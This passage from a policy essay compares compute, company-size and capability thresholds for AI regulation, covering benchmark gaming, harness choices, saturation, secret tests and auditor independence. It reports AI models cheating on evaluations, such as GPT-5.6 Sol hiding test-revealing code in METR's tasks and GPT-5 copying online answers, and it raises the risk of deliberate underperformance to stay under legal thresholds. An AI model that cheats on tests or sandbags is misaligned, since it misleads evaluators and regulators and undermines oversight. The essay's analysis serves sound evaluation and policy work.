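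Dean and Larsen expect some help from inside the companies, because chief executives and directors would want to be sure they weren't signing false statements. They acknowledge that executives might lie, or that employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure.

Their summary of this estimate gives neither the base for the percentage nor its derivation. If the error is 6 per cent of the reported R&D figure, a company that reports 20 units might really be using 21.2, a negligible difference. If it is 6 per cent of all the company's compute, the true figure might be 26 units, nearly a third more than the cap allows. It is safer for a regulator to assume the second reading, because misfiled work could come from any part of the company's compute.

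On that reading, the audit could be wrong by 6 percentage points, so a regulator that wanted to be sure of staying below 20 per cent would have to set the cap at 14. The 5 per cent that the AI Futures Project leaves for capabilities research would be smaller than the possible error, so a company could more than double that research without the audit showing it. Under an absolute cap, the problem gets worse as the fleet grows. At 330 units, an error of 6 per cent of the fleet is about 20 units, as much as the whole research allowance under a 20-unit cap.

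The 6 per cent is also an estimate based on argument, for a system that is still a proposal. Dean and Larsen write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. A trial audit would give a better figure, although a company with no cap to meet would have little reason to try the kinds of evasion the audit is meant to catch.

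## Are capability measures harder to game?

A capability score indicates a model's danger more directly than a count of training operations, but developers can influence it too. Most developers now want high scores because customers compare models, but some would want low scores if high ones brought legal duties. A developer can arrange a poor test result without making its model less capable, whereas cutting training compute usually produces a weaker model.

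Nearly all the published evidence of gaming concerns developers who wanted high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which Hooker co-wrote, found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. It also found that some companies could withdraw scores they did not like. If 27 versions were equally good and luck gave their scores a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would typically score about 10 points above the average and the worst about 10 below. A developer near a legal threshold could submit the lowest-scoring version to stay under it.

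### One model, two scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, carries out its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

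| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A law that applied to models scoring above 70 per cent would cover Astra in the second harness and exempt it in the first.

In July, OpenAI objected to the official set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had good reason to look for this improvement. If a score above 30 per cent had triggered expensive duties, it could have accepted the official 13.3 and said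 nothing about the settings.

ARC Prize now reports results from both its Standard harness, which compares all models under the same conditions, and its Provider Adapter, which shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A safety regulator should care more about the second result, because a criminal will use the best tools available. But the developer knows those tools best, so the regulator would partly depend on the developer to set up a test that brings out the model's full ability.

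Mixing the two harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent.

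### When a model cheats

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated on some tasks. In its intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed the tests it would have to pass, and in one case it extracted source code describing the expected answer.

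METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours. If a law set the threshold at 40 hours, the model would be exempt under the first method and covered under the other two. The 71-hour estimate has a 95 per cent range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

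None of these methods is clearly right. Marking a stolen answer as a failure can underrate a model that could have worked it out, while marking it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Under METR's usual method, cheating lowers a model's score, so a safety law based on that score could exempt a model because it cheated. That would be a poor reason for an exemption, especially since finding a hidden test may take some of the skills that a hacker needs.

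*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes the same problem in tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. On the 40 hacking tasks of a test called Cybench, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task with an answer it had found online, and one case of OpenAI's o3 doing so. Cutting off the internet would prevent this, but testers would then be measuring the model without a tool that real attackers could give it.

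Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model that deliberately underperforms could stay below a threshold and avoid the restrictions that crossing it would bring.

### Faulty and familiar questions

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes, for example because a model had not guessed a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

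That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole test. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, so a legal threshold of 85 per cent would exempt it. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most problems that were too easy to pass.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original problems or repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (6.2 per cent of the test) that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Flawed problems therefore lowered scores and those seen in training raised them, so correcting for only one of these effects could not show a model's real ability.

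OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's public tasks are broken. The best models had scored 80.3 per cent, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. This is possible because some tests accept incomplete repairs. Models may also have copied answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

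### How soon a score goes out of date

A test is saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used tests. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the standard error, which measures how large a gap chance alone would tend to produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is

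S = e^(−R²)

and a value near 1 means that the leading models are practically tied.

Suppose a test has 500 questions and the five best models score between 76 and 81 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues' method gives an index of about 0.85, which they class as high. But to stop very large tests from dominating the results, they count 500 questions as about 22, the square root of 500. Using all 500 gives an index of about 0.02, which they class as low. When they tested the effect of this choice, the ranking of the tests hardly changed, but only 18.3 per cent of the tests stayed in the same one of five classes, so the figure of 29 is uncertain.

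Individual tests show more plainly how fast scores can rise. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, though defects in the test may account for some of the gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that one model scored at or near the maximum on three tests, with 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench (hacking).

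A legal threshold of 50 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro would have gone from covering no model to covering the leading models in less time than passes between California's reviews. Legislators could raise it to 90, but soon the best models might all score 99, and officials would have to choose a new test and argue about which score on it was equivalent to the old one. A compute threshold has no such ceiling, because legislators can always raise it from 10^26 to 10^27.

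A score threshold lasts longer if the law is meant to catch a known danger. If a score of 60 per cent on a sound test showed that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it would still show that once every model reached 60. The law would then cover many models, but for a good reason, and its threshold would not have to fall as algorithms improved.

### Secret questions

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model on them. Hiding them from the developer is difficult, because most leading models run only on computers the developer controls, and a tester who uses the ordinary connection sends every question there in readable form. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that the tester still has to trust the developer.

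Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tried to remove most of this trust with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory. The developer and the tester each check a signed fingerprint of the software inside. The developer then sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections, so neither sees the other's material. The tester receives the overall results and the enclave shuts down. Trask and colleagues used this method to run private safety questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and reported a computing overhead of under 5 per cent.

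The protection holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not work together to break it. In the pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the testers depended heavily on the chip makers to keep their questions from Google. Someone would also have to check that the model in the enclave was the one the company used elsewhere. A tester who sees only overall results cannot check the answers for signs of cheating, so software inside the enclave would have to do it.

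Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent saturation, because models can also get better at the skills being tested. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, but only four of their 60 tests were private, too few to rule out a fairly large benefit from secrecy.

Secret tests are also hard to contest. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an independent audit of that test in which 15 to 24 per cent of the cases were judged unsolvable. OpenAI could criticise ARC-AGI-3 because it could inspect the harness and the public games. A developer that disputed its result on the classified hacking test that Executive Order 14409 calls for could not inspect the test. This matters little while the scheme is voluntary, but a company facing a fine would reasonably ask to see the evidence. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) observes that the owners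 of private tests control access, content and scoring, and that AI testing has no appeals process like those for important human examinations.

Publishing half the questions is a common compromise. If a model scores 85 per cent on the public half and 65 per cent on the private half, its developer may have trained it on the public questions. The comparison is less useful when a developer wants a low score and can get one on both halves. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that developers may still tune their models too closely to the type of task. A regulator could go further by publishing the test harness and all retired questions, and letting a cleared independent panel hear disputes about the current questions.

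### Who runs the test

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to want a particular score, but it may need the developer's cooperation. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

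Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes companies that rank AI models while also supplying training data for them. A company that ranks a customer's model low might lose that customer. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They propose four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

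Government testing would be more independent, but the agency would need enough staff to do it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines an OpenAI proposal that would require CAISI to test frontier models before release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release its model anyway, so an understaffed agency would offer little protection. Khan also notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and that OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies it tests. Legislatures do not yet have a test on which to base a threshold for either danger.

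### Several tests, and penalties for lying

Using several tests makes it harder to benefit from a flaw in one of them. When its time horizon measure proved unreliable, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. But OpenAI had supplied those scores, so they were not a fully independent check.

How a law combines tests also matters. Suppose five tests each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless models, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to trigger duties, the law will wrongly cover about 23 per cent of harmless models (1 − 0.95^5). If all five tests must flag a model, false alarms almost disappear, but a developer can escape the duties by scoring low on a single test.

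Penalties can deter false reports, provided the law defines what a developer must report. A company that reported only Astra's 62.7 per cent would be telling the truth, and would break the law only if it also had to disclose every harness it tried, every version it tested and how it treated cheating. The penalty must also be large enough. California's current maximum is $1 million per violation, but if a false score saves a company $5 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable.

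### Compute, company size and capability compared

| | Training compute | Company size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How early is it known? | Before training, from the developer's plan | After the accounting year, or earlier if the law counts planned spending | Mostly after training; tests of unfinished versions can mislead |
| Who can verify it? | Inspectors or cloud companies with chip records; others can only estimate | Financial auditors, who already check revenue; AI spending takes more work | Testers with full access to the model; outsiders can also check a public test for faults |
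| How does it drift? | Better algorithms bring capable models below the line, while larger budgets take ordinary ones above it | Inflation and industry growth take ordinary companies above the line | Scores rise until the test no longer separates models; a score tied to a known danger lasts longer |
| How can a company game it? | Small cuts, distillation, uncounted work, longer reasoning | Delayed sales, relabelled spending, divided ownership, outside suppliers | A weak harness, the worst of many versions, deliberate underperformance |
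| What does a wrong result cost? | A harmless model goes through unnecessary tests, or a dangerous one gets none | A low-risk company pays for compliance, or a risky small one escapes the heavier duties | A harmless model faces restrictions, or a dangerous one goes on sale with an apparently clean result |

A capability test produces more false alarms when a regulator tests more harmless models. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. If a regulator tests 200 models, two of them dangerous, it should expect about 20 false alarms. If a compute threshold first reduces the group to 20 models and keeps both dangerous ones, the regulator should expect about two false alarms. In either case, the test has a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one of the dangerous models.
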